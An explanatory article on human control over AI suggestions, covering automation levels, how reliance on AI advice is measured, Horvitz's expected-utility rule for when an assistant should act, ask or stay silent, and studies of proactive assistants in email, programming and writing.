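# AI suggestions under human control, and how adjustable assistance affects reliance

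## Suggestion, decision authority and reliance

Many AI systems make suggestions and let a person decide whether to accept, change or ignore them. For example, a mail program may suggest the end of a sentence, a diagnostic tool a probable disease, and a coding assistant a change to a file. Engineers first studied this arrangement in remote-controlled vehicles, cockpits and process plants, and researchers now also study it in writing, medicine, teaching and software. They mostly want to know how much of the work the machine should do and whether people follow its suggestions when they should.

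An employee has to tell a client that a project will be two months late. An AI model in her email program could offer four levels of assistance. It could stay silent while she writes. It could ask a question, such as whether she wants the client to agree to a new date or only to know about the delay. It could write a complete draft for her to send, edit or delete. Or it could write and send the message itself, and she would find out from her sent folder.

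With both the question and the draft, the client receives nothing until the employee acts. Each is a *soft intervention*, a proposal from the AI that doesn't affect the outcome, here what the client gets, until a person accepts or adapts it. A draft may well change what the employee thinks as soon as she reads it. (The term has an unrelated meaning in causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, where it refers to a change in how a variable depends on its causes that does not fix the variable's value.)

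She also has *decision authority* over the email, which is the recognised power to decide what happens, regardless of who proposed it. This authority comes from her job, so she would have it even if the AI had written every word. To have *effective control*, she also needs the information, skill, time and freedom to use that authority. *Initiative* refers to who starts the contribution. The program might produce the same draft because she pressed a button or because it detected an unanswered message, and her authority over the draft would be the same in either case. The *level of automation* is how much of the task the machine does, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. This level can change, and engineers call the automation *adaptive* if the system changes it and *adaptable* if the user does.

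### Ten levels and four stages

The scale that most later work builds on comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the operator's part changes with the degree of automation. Their ten levels, in the version that became standard, look like this when applied to the email:

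| Level | What the computer does | The late-project email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She writes alone |
| 2 | Lays out the complete set of options | A list of every way to break the news |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Three drafts in different tones |
| 4 | Suggests one option | One draft |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One draft with a button that sends it |
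| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The draft goes out in ten minutes unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The program sends the email and notifies her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | She may or may not get a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Her wishes play no part |

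Soft intervention covers levels 2 to 5. Level 5 is easy to confuse with level 6, because the employee can stop the email at both. At level 5 the AI sends the email only if she approves it, whereas at level 6 it sends the email unless she objects, even if she hasn't responded because she was in a meeting for an hour. The AI's question about what she wants from the client has no obvious place on the scale, because the levels describe ways of handling a set of options and the question helps her work out what her options are.

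Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting), each of which can have its own level of automation. For the email, software might collect the earlier correspondence, work out what the client is likely to object to, settle on an approach and a wording, and send. Software that suggests a draft typically automates much of the first three stages and none of the fourth. Describing the automation by stage is more informative than calling it "level 4" because it shows where errors can occur. If the software missed a message in which the client asked to hear any bad news by phone, the draft will be wrong for a reason that nothing in its text reveals, and the employee's full authority over whether to send it won't help her notice.

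Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single scale from human control to computer automation because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He argues that designers absorbed this assumption and admits that his own textbook repeated it. He also finds it in the six levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board had already judged levels of automation unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

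Shneiderman's alternative is a plane, with automation along one axis and human control along the other. A camera can be high on both, because it does a great deal automatically while the photographer still decides what to photograph. A surgical robot's automation adds to the surgeon's control by allowing finer cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with little human control, since they must act before anyone could intervene. A mousetrap has little of either. Cycling and piano playing combine high control with little automation, and people like them that way because mastery is a large part of the appeal.

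Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, depended on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, and the pilots had not been trained to override it. Excessive human control also kills people, so he approves of ignition locks that test a driver's breath and train systems that limit speed on curves. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these dangers over-automation and over-control, and stresses that the right amount of each depends on how fast the system must act and how much people need to learn from doing the task.

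The email example supports Shneiderman's view. A complete draft with a send button is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, so it seems halfway to autonomy. On his plane, it can be near the top of both the automation and human control axes, because the software has done almost all the writing and the employee decides what the client sees. If the program moved from suggesting phrases to suggesting whole drafts, automation would increase but her authority would not change.

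Shneiderman argues from examples and places each device on the plane by judgement. His "human control" also combines things that can vary separately, such as authority and knowledge. An employee may have complete authority over a draft about a contract she has never read. The older scale is still useful for the narrower task of identifying who has to act before an output takes effect.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

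The right to refuse an AI's suggestions does little good if people accept every suggestion, and it does harm if they refuse good ones. To study how people use this right, researchers had to distinguish two ideas that people treat as one in everyday speech.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. They connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload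 and self-confidence also affect reliance.

People can also rely on advice from a source they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because they have concluded it is still the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, go further, calling trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

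*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Questionnaires are therefore informative about reliance, but a study that uses only questionnaires leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

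*Over-reliance* means following AI output that is wrong. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. In another of their examples, paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is demanding because even someone with well-calibrated trust, who correctly believes that an assistant is right three times out of four, still has to identify which answers are wrong.

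*Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or over evidence that contradicts it, is one cause of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists it with complacency among the reasons people follow bad advice, and lists aversion to algorithms and confidence in one's own ability as reasons for under-reliance. A person can also follow wrong advice without any bias. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors follow no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow it always when it performs better than the person on average, and never when it performs worse. Someone who applies this policy to a system that performs better than they do will sometimes act on wrong output even though their reasoning is sound.

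### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turned these definitions into two measures. In their procedure, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. They count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two must then be right.

*Relative AI reliance* concerns the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct:

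relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

*Relative self-reliance* concerns the cases in which the person's first answer was correct and the advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the correct answer ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would never make an avoidable mistake about which answer to rely on. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical limit, since nobody can detect errors that have no pattern.

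Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI adviser and always keeps an answer that the AI confirms.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 20 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |

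Relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.4. The person alone would have been right in 50 + 15 = 65 cases, and the AI alone in 50 + 25 = 75. Together they are right in 50 + 20 + 6 = 76.

The pair beats the AI by a single case. Compared with accepting all the advice, the person rescues 6 decisions by holding firm against wrong advice and spoils 5 by refusing correct advice. If the person held firm in only 3 of the 15 cases, relative self-reliance would fall to 0.2 and the pair would score 73%, below the AI alone. A person improves on the AI only if the rescued decisions outnumber the spoiled ones. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer decisions to rescue and more to spoil.

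Even the 73% is a clear gain over the person's own 65%. Schemmer and colleagues apply a stricter standard and speak of appropriate reliance only where the pair outperforms both the person and the AI.

Counting how often people end up agreeing with the AI is simpler, but it can overstate reliance. This share is usually called the *agreement fraction*, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it alongside the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the example, the final answer matches the AI's in 89 cases out of 100, but in 60 of those the person had already given the same answer before seeing any advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used the same measures in a study of 46 people telling colds from influenza and dengue fever. They explain that such cases have to be excluded because,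 when the first answer and the advice coincide, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

In the 10 cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, the person still acted on wrong output. Leaving these cases out makes sense if the aim is to learn what the advice changed. Schemmer and colleagues see a large ethical difference between AI advice that leads someone to abandon a correct answer and advice that only confirms a mistake the person would have made anyway.

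The switch fraction leaves out the initial agreements, but it still doesn't measure whether the switches were correct. The person in the example switched in 29 of 40 disagreements, 20 times correctly and 9 times wrongly. Someone else could also switch 29 times but be correct in only 14. Agreement would still be 89% and the switch fraction 72.5%, but accuracy would drop to 64%, slightly worse than working alone. If the 29 switches were chosen as well as possible, accuracy would be 86%. Schoeffer and colleagues derive such ranges for the general case. In their example, an AI is right in 7 out of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 out of 10, so accuracy can range from 40% to 100%.

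They also use "over-reliance" differently from above, to mean following the AI more often than it is right. By that standard, someone who follows a 75%-accurate adviser in exactly 75% of cases relies on it to the right degree, even if the advice was wrong in many of the cases where they followed it. The case-by-case definition avoids this problem.

### What the measures show, and where they strain

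In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, participants switched to its correct advice 29.59% of the time (relative AI reliance) and held firm against its wrong advice 71.87% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. That seems too generous, because participants still gave in to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost the same rate as for correct advice. This looks more like reluctance to change an answer than an ability to recognize wrong advice.

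Other participants saw the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.87%, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Their relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69.45%. They switched somewhat more often when switching was right than when it was wrong, so the highlighted words may have helped them a little to tell good advice from bad, but they did not do significantly better with the AI than alone.

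Explanations can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the gain in relative AI reliance could be anywhere from under 1% to about 33%), but the pattern is what one would expect if examples simply made the AI more persuasive.

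*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. The definition judges each choice by whether the AI turned out to be right, which the person could not know when choosing. For example, a doctor might follow a system that is right 95% of the time when she has no other information about a patient. If the system is wrong about that patient, the definition counts her choice as over-reliance, even though following the system was the correct decision.

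The paper instead defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, and compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from losses caused by failing to tell which recommendations to follow. Someone who follows too often may only need to know the AI's accuracy, while someone who can't tell which recommendations to follow needs better evidence about each case. The measures of Schemmer and colleagues don't separate these losses, although reading the two scores together, as with the hotel reviews, gives a fair idea of which kind of loss is occurring.

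The method depends on having participants answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. If they are right, the method causes some of the under-reliance it measures, possibly including some of the stubbornness over hotel reviews. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were also novices, so the results provide little evidence about professionals with years of practice at the task.

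Reliance is even harder to measure for the late-project email. The employee usually sees the draft before writing anything, so there is no first answer to compare it with, and there is no answer key for judging the wording. The two reliance measures suit diagnoses, fraud checks and other decisions that somebody can later score. For drafts and ideas, researchers have to look instead at the quality of the finished text and how much of it still comes from the person who signs it.

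## When a system should act, suggest or stay silent

In *mixed-initiative interaction*, either the person or the software can start a contribution, as with the drafts in the employee's email program. Designers have to decide when the software should act without being asked, and whether it should finish the job or only offer to.

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should act without being asked. Some were building agents that monitored users' activity and acted automatically. Others, including Shneiderman, preferred to improve the tools that people operate directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches. Researchers on AI assistants still build on his rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing.

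### Horvitz's calendar assistant

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz had initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was higher, LookOut asked whether the user wanted help. If it was higher still, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment without asking. When it couldn't find a specific time, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month.

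Even when LookOut acted, the user had to check the appointment and save it. A wrong guess therefore put an unwanted window on the screen but did not book a meeting. Users could also turn the automation off and start LookOut themselves by clicking an icon.

Horvitz treated timing as a separate problem. He recorded how long people read a message before they opened the calendar by hand, and found that they spent more time on longer messages, though not in proportion to length. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored a question, LookOut removed it after a while, waiting longer when it had estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

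### The expected-utility rule

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, given evidence such as the text of the email. For each option:

expected utility = *p* × (value if the user wants the action) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the user doesn't)

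Suppose a program detects what looks like a meeting request and, unlike LookOut, can book the meeting outright. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act (book the meeting) | 10 | −20 | 30*p* − 20 |
| Suggest (offer to book it) | 7 | −2 | 9*p* − 2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the user wants help, a suggestion is less useful than an action because the user has to read and approve it. But an unwanted suggestion is only a brief interruption, whereas an unwanted action, such as booking a meeting, could send invitations to the wrong people.

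Suggesting is better than silence when 9*p* − 2 is above 0, which means *p* is above 2/9, or about 0.22. Acting is better than suggesting when 30*p* − 20 is above 9*p* − 2, which means *p* is above 18/21, or about 0.86. The program should therefore stay silent below 0.22, suggest between 0.22 and 0.86, and act above 0.86. If it could not suggest, it should act above 0.67. The option to suggest prevents some rash bookings and produces some offers when the program would otherwise have done nothing.

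Both thresholds follow the same formula. When a program moves from a cautious option to a bolder one, it risks some extra harm if the user doesn't want the action and gains some extra benefit if they do:

threshold = extra harm ÷ (extra harm + extra benefit)

Acting instead of suggesting adds 18 points of harm if the booking is wrong and 3 points of benefit if it is right, so the threshold for acting is 18/21, or about 0.86. If the user can easily undo a wrong booking, reducing its harm to 5 points, the extra harm from acting falls to 3. The threshold is then 3/6, so the program should act when *p* is at least 0.5.

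So far the example has assumed that users refuse every suggestion they don't want. Suppose instead that they accept half of the unwanted suggestions and lose the full 20 points each time they do. An unwanted suggestion then loses them an average of 12 points, 2 from the interruption and 10 from the damage. With −12 in place of −2, suggesting is better than silence only above a probability of 12/19, or 0.63, and acting is better than suggesting above 8/11, or 0.73.

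| Case | Stay silent | Suggest | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action costs 20, users refuse all unwanted suggestions | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| Wrong action costs 5, users refuse all unwanted suggestions | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| Wrong action costs 20, users accept half of unwanted suggestions | below 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.73 | above 0.73 |

If users accept 60% of unwanted suggestions, suggesting is not the best option at any value of *p*. The case for suggesting therefore depends on people refusing bad suggestions. In the hotel-review experiment, participants gave in to wrong advice about 28% of the time. At that rate, suggesting would be best when *p* is between 0.52 and 0.81, which is still a useful range but less than half as wide as the original.

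In the third case, the threshold for acting without asking oddly falls from 0.86 to 0.73 when users become careless, because a check that often fails is worth less. The rule is based only on outcomes, so it leaves out whether the program has any right to book the meeting.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unasked, deals with this by making permission a hard limit. The program first rules out everything the user hasn't authorised, then compares the remaining options. Only verified consent can widen the permission, so a habit of accepting suggestions doesn't widen it. If the careless user in the example had never authorised bookings, the program would stay silent when *p* was 0.63 or lower and suggest, rather than act, at any higher value.

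### Where the values come from

The rule works well only if its estimates of *p* and of the values are accurate. Horvitz points out that the values change with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, so the threshold for acting should rise. It should fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. LookOut had default values, but users could enter their own or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting.

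The penalty for an interruption can be much higher than the 2 points in the example. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. If the penalty for an unwanted suggestion were 7 points instead of 2, the program should stay silent until *p* reached 0.5.

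Designers of AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, must also decide when an agent should ask its user a question. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a version of Horvitz's rule to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. The model estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time.

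A simple limit on the number of questions may save more of the user's attention. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. They scored the agents on task performance and on how much attention their questions demanded. A question counted as more demanding if it was hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. With no limit, agents scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks and 29.5 on attention demand. An adaptation of the value-of-information method lowered the task score to 47.4 and left attention demand no lower, at 30.7. Limits of one to three questions lowered the task score further, to 44.7 on average, but cut attention demand to 13.7.

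Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention, but here another language model played the users. Human judges broadly supported the measure of how much attention a conversation demands, agreeing with it 75% of the time about which of two conversations with the same number of questions took more effort. The models that asked the most questions weren't the ones that gained the most from asking, so much of the room for improvement is in choosing better questions.

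### Help on request or after a pause

Another approach is to leave the timing to the user. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared two ways of doing this with 66 people who solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. They divided the participants into three groups of 22. One group had no AI. Another had a help button and chose how many moves the AI should make. In the timer group, players chose before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Any action they took restarted the timer.

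The user has already fixed what triggers this timer, so Tang and colleagues would not call it proactive. The experiment therefore compares asking for help in the moment with arranging it in advance. The AI also moved the cars itself instead of suggesting moves. It always followed the shortest solution, but players could stop it partway.

Each puzzle started with a budget of $3. Every second cost 1 cent and every AI move cost 5 cents, and participants received the average of what they had left as a bonus. Both AI groups wasted fewer moves than the group without AI, but they made no more progress on the puzzles overall. The group without AI also kept more money than the timer group, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). In puzzles where the AI helped, it made about 24 moves for the button group and 21 for the timer group. Since 24 moves cost $1.20, the AI had to save the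 button group about two minutes per puzzle to cover its cost.

The button and timer groups did not differ significantly in progress, money left or use of the AI. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness higher, at 5.0 out of 7 against 4.1, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.097). It became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got. The timer may have affected both, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer a timer.

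People's preferences about when to get help may depend on how they work. Among participants without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves said they would want help only on request. Of the 9 who used trial and error, 5 would have liked help after failed attempts.

### Finding a good moment

A pause was a reasonable sign of being stuck in Rush Hour, where every second cost money and the players had chosen the idle time themselves. Pauses work less well as a sign in programming. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) had 18 computer science students write small programs with three assistants based on the language model GPT-4. One responded only to requests, while the other two also sent messages and edited code unprompted. One trigger was 30 seconds without activity, which the designers had intended as a sign of low mental workload. Participants reported that they were often thinking hard at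 such moments. They preferred to try solving the problem first and ask for help if they failed.

Students engaged more often when an assistant intervened just after they had finished a step. They engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed pasting in several lines of code and 67% of those that followed running the program, compared with 53% of all 398 interventions. They found 12% of the 398 disruptive and ignored or didn't notice the rest. On a seven-point scale for disruption, they rated the request-only assistant 1.56, the proactive assistant that displayed what the AI was doing and where 3.78, and the other proactive assistant 4.61. They took about the same time to finish with all three.

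Professional programmers also responded better at natural breaks. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 of them for five days as they used an assistant that offered to improve their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the offers made after a commit, when a programmer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the offers made after they had declined an edit by the AI. Offering more help just after a refusal therefore seems a poor strategy, at least when the offer comes from the same assistant.

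Both programming studies found that people interpreted unprompted help faster than help they had asked for. In the field study, they took an average of 45 seconds for unprompted suggestions and 101 seconds for answers to requests. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what the programmers were doing. But people may ask about harder problems, or read an answer they asked for more carefully, so the difference may not come from better timing.

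In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten participants played a game with an AI helper. Four also objected to the timing of its help, which appeared after every move, sometimes before they had finished a change. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked it when they had asked for it.

In writing, the right moment also depends on what the system offers. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) used a fixed trigger of 20 seconds without activity and concluded that the timing should vary with the kind of support and the writer. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used another assistant for a week judged its timing good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. The length of a pause in typing doesn't by itself show whether a writer is stuck, planning or rereading.

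### Effects on programming and writing

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unprompted help improves programming work in a randomised experiment with 65 students. Each student programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, all based on the language model GPT-4o. The proactive assistants displayed short summaries of possible bug fixes, new features or tests, which the student could open, use or ignore. The share of automated tests that the students' code passed rose by about 12%, 18% and 12% with the three versions.

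The students' opinions varied more than their results. Between 80% and 90% preferred the proactive assistant to ordinary chat when it waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. Only 47% did when it waited 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three. Many in that group found it distracting, even though their code still passed more tests than with ordinary chat. A designer who looked only at test results would miss this distraction, which is a good reason for people to turn the assistant off.

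However, the proactive assistants could read the student's code, unlike the ordinary chat assistant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than from the assistant offering help unprompted. One participant preferred the proactive assistant for this reason. *Assistance or Disruption?* gave all its assistants the same model and instructions and found no difference in completion time, but its study was much smaller, and nearly all participants finished every task, which left little room for improvement.

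In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people as they outlined stories. Another 15 participants secretly played the part of the AI, choosing and sometimes editing suggestions that a language model had generated. In one 45-minute session, the writer received "intrusive" suggestions, which were next sentences the writer could add to the story with a click. In the other session, the writer received gentler suggestions, which were questions and ideas about the plot that could not be inserted directly. Both kinds appeared in the same sidebar without a request, so they differed in content but not in who took the initiative.

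The writers reported more autonomy and ownership with the gentler suggestions, but also more mental effort and time pressure. In terms of Horvitz's rule, an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted finished sentence, because there is nothing to insert by mistake, but a question also saves the writer less work when help is welcome.

Writers typed about 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did on average, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the suggestions helped people get going again. But the people playing the AI often made suggestions when the writer seemed stuck, and stuck writers tend to speed up eventually without help. The experiment had no session without suggestions, so it can't separate the two explanations. However, eight of the 15 writers said the AI was especially helpful when they were blocked.

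The people playing the AI could see the writer's face and screen and hear the writer think aloud. Some writers still found the suggestions too frequent, or received them after the story had moved on, so better sensors alone are unlikely to solve the timing problem.

### Needs that people do not notice

A help button is the safest way to avoid unwanted interruptions, but it works only for people who realise that they need help. A player who is stuck in Rush Hour knows it, while a programmer may not know that their code contains an error. Kuo and colleagues chose code quality as their assistant's focus partly because quality problems often go unnoticed during development. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said that the proactive assistant suggested things they "didn't know to ask for".

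The worked example can include this difference. It gave silence a value of 0, which assumes that an unmet need does no harm. If the user will notice the need and press a button, silence is worth 6 points, compared with 7 for a suggestion. A suggestion then adds only 1 point of benefit for its 2 points of possible harm, so the program should wait until *p* reaches 0.67. If the user won't notice and will lose 10 points as a result, a suggestion adds 17 points of benefit, and the program should offer it once *p* reaches 0.11. Much of the disagreement over who should start the help is about which of these situations people are in.

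Software that learns from what users do will tend to underestimate the needs they overlook. LookOut kept learning by recording whether people opened the calendar soon after reading a message. If someone overlooked a request for a meeting, LookOut counted the message as irrelevant to scheduling. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) describes a similar filter for programming, which predicts at each pause in typing whether the programmer would reject a suggestion and hides those it expects to be rejected. This reduces interruptions, but it can also hide a correct warning that programmers tend to dismiss. Tang and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that the help is worth having. As the worked example showed, the rate can also be high because people accept suggestions they should refuse.

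The employee with the late project is in the second situation if her client once asked to hear any bad news by phone and she has forgotten. She has no reason to press a help button, and the program can't tell from her past behaviour that she would want a reminder. If the program finds the old message, it can show her a one-line note before she sends the email. Reading it will take her a few seconds if she has already decided that an email is fine, and could prevent an awkward conversation if she hasn't.

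## Questions, tips, drafts and rewrites as ways of suggesting ideas

The one-line note about a phone call gives the employee a fact and leaves her email unchanged. The program could instead rewrite the whole email around that fact. Designers have to decide how much of the finished work a suggestion should contain, as well as when to make it. Experiments on ideas and writing show that this choice affects the quality of the result, the effort it takes and whether people feel the result is theirs.

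### Six forms of suggestion

Suppose someone writes "Put parking sensors on a wheelchair" as an idea for reusing car parts. An AI model could respond in at least six ways, ordered in the table by how much of the final text it supplies.

| Form | What the AI supplies | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective question | "When is it hardest for a wheelchair user to know what is behind them?" | Finds the answer and writes everything |
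| Tip | "Use a warning that people can feel, because beeping is annoying indoors." | Decides whether to use the tip and writes everything |
| Marked place to edit | A highlight on "wheelchair", with "walking frame" as an alternative | Decides whether to change the word, and to what |
| Next sentence | "When something is close behind, the armrest vibrates." | Writes the other sentences |
| Paragraph | Five sentences on where the sensors go, how the warning works and who would buy it | Checks and edits |
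| Full rewrite | A new description to replace the original | Accepts it, edits it or keeps the original |

All six are soft interventions if the original stays in place until the person accepts a change. They are ordered by the AI's share of the wording, which can differ greatly from its share of the ideas. The tip and the next sentence in the table contain the same idea, a warning that people can feel, but only the sentence is ready to insert. The question "Could the armrest vibrate?" would also contain that idea.

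Researchers compare these forms partly by *perceived ownership*, which is how far people feel that an idea or text is their own, regardless of who legally owns it. Some participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) took ownership to mean that the text contained their own ideas, and others that they had done the writing themselves. A person can have one without the other, since an AI can write a paragraph using only their ideas, or give a tip that supplies the main idea but none of the words.

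### Questions, tips and rewriting compared

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared three of these forms in an experiment with 486 people in the UK. Participants had to invent a new use for a car's existing features, such as its sensors, cameras or brakes. Of the five groups, those with AI used the language model GPT-4.1.

In the question group, participants started with their own idea. The chatbot used facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields to introduce three alternatives. Participants chose one, and the chatbot asked questions to help them develop it. In the suggestion group, the chatbot offered three alternative ideas and then three tips for elaborating, and participants revised their idea in a text box. In the rewriting group, participants entered an idea of at most ten words, and the AI rewrote it in one go. They could edit the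 result before submitting it. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot however they liked, and a fifth had no AI. Maier and colleagues call the question and suggestion modes "human-led" and the rewriting mode "model-led".

Four people with experience in a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness, and the average of these ratings was its quality score. An idea's diversity score was higher when its meaning was further from the average of the other ideas in its group.

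| Group | Idea quality | Diversity | Perceived ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas, raising quality by 0.55 standard deviations compared with no AI. Questions raised quality by 0.36. The gains from suggestions (0.13) and the ordinary chatbot (0.02) were too small to distinguish from chance.

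Rewriting also made the ideas more alike. The question group's ideas were 0.76 standard deviations more diverse than the rewriting group's, and its members felt 0.57 standard deviations more ownership. The suggestion group's leads over the rewriting group, 0.27 on diversity and 0.18 on ownership, were not significant. According to the paper's abstract, the human-led approach in general improves ideas, diversity and ownership, but in this experiment only the question group had all three benefits.

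The question group felt more ownership than the groups given other forms of help. They still felt about a third of a standard deviation less ownership than people who worked without AI, so questions probably reduced ownership somewhat.

Questions didn't reduce workload either. The question group's workload was about the same as that of people working alone and 0.86 standard deviations higher than the rewriting group's. The extra work didn't seem to put people off, since the question group gave its chatbot the highest average ratings for enjoyment and usefulness.

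Maier and colleagues coded 20 conversations from each AI group to see what people did with the AI's contributions. In the rewriting group, 90% of participants accepted the new version without adding anything. In the suggestion group, 25% added nothing and 55% made minor additions, often of features that the AI had already suggested. In the question group, 60% developed their ideas substantially and 40% went further and added something new. Suggestions took nearly as much effort as questions but led to much less development. Maier and colleagues think that a fully worked-out example may fix people's attention on one solution, and that laypeople may not know enough to judge tips about car technology.

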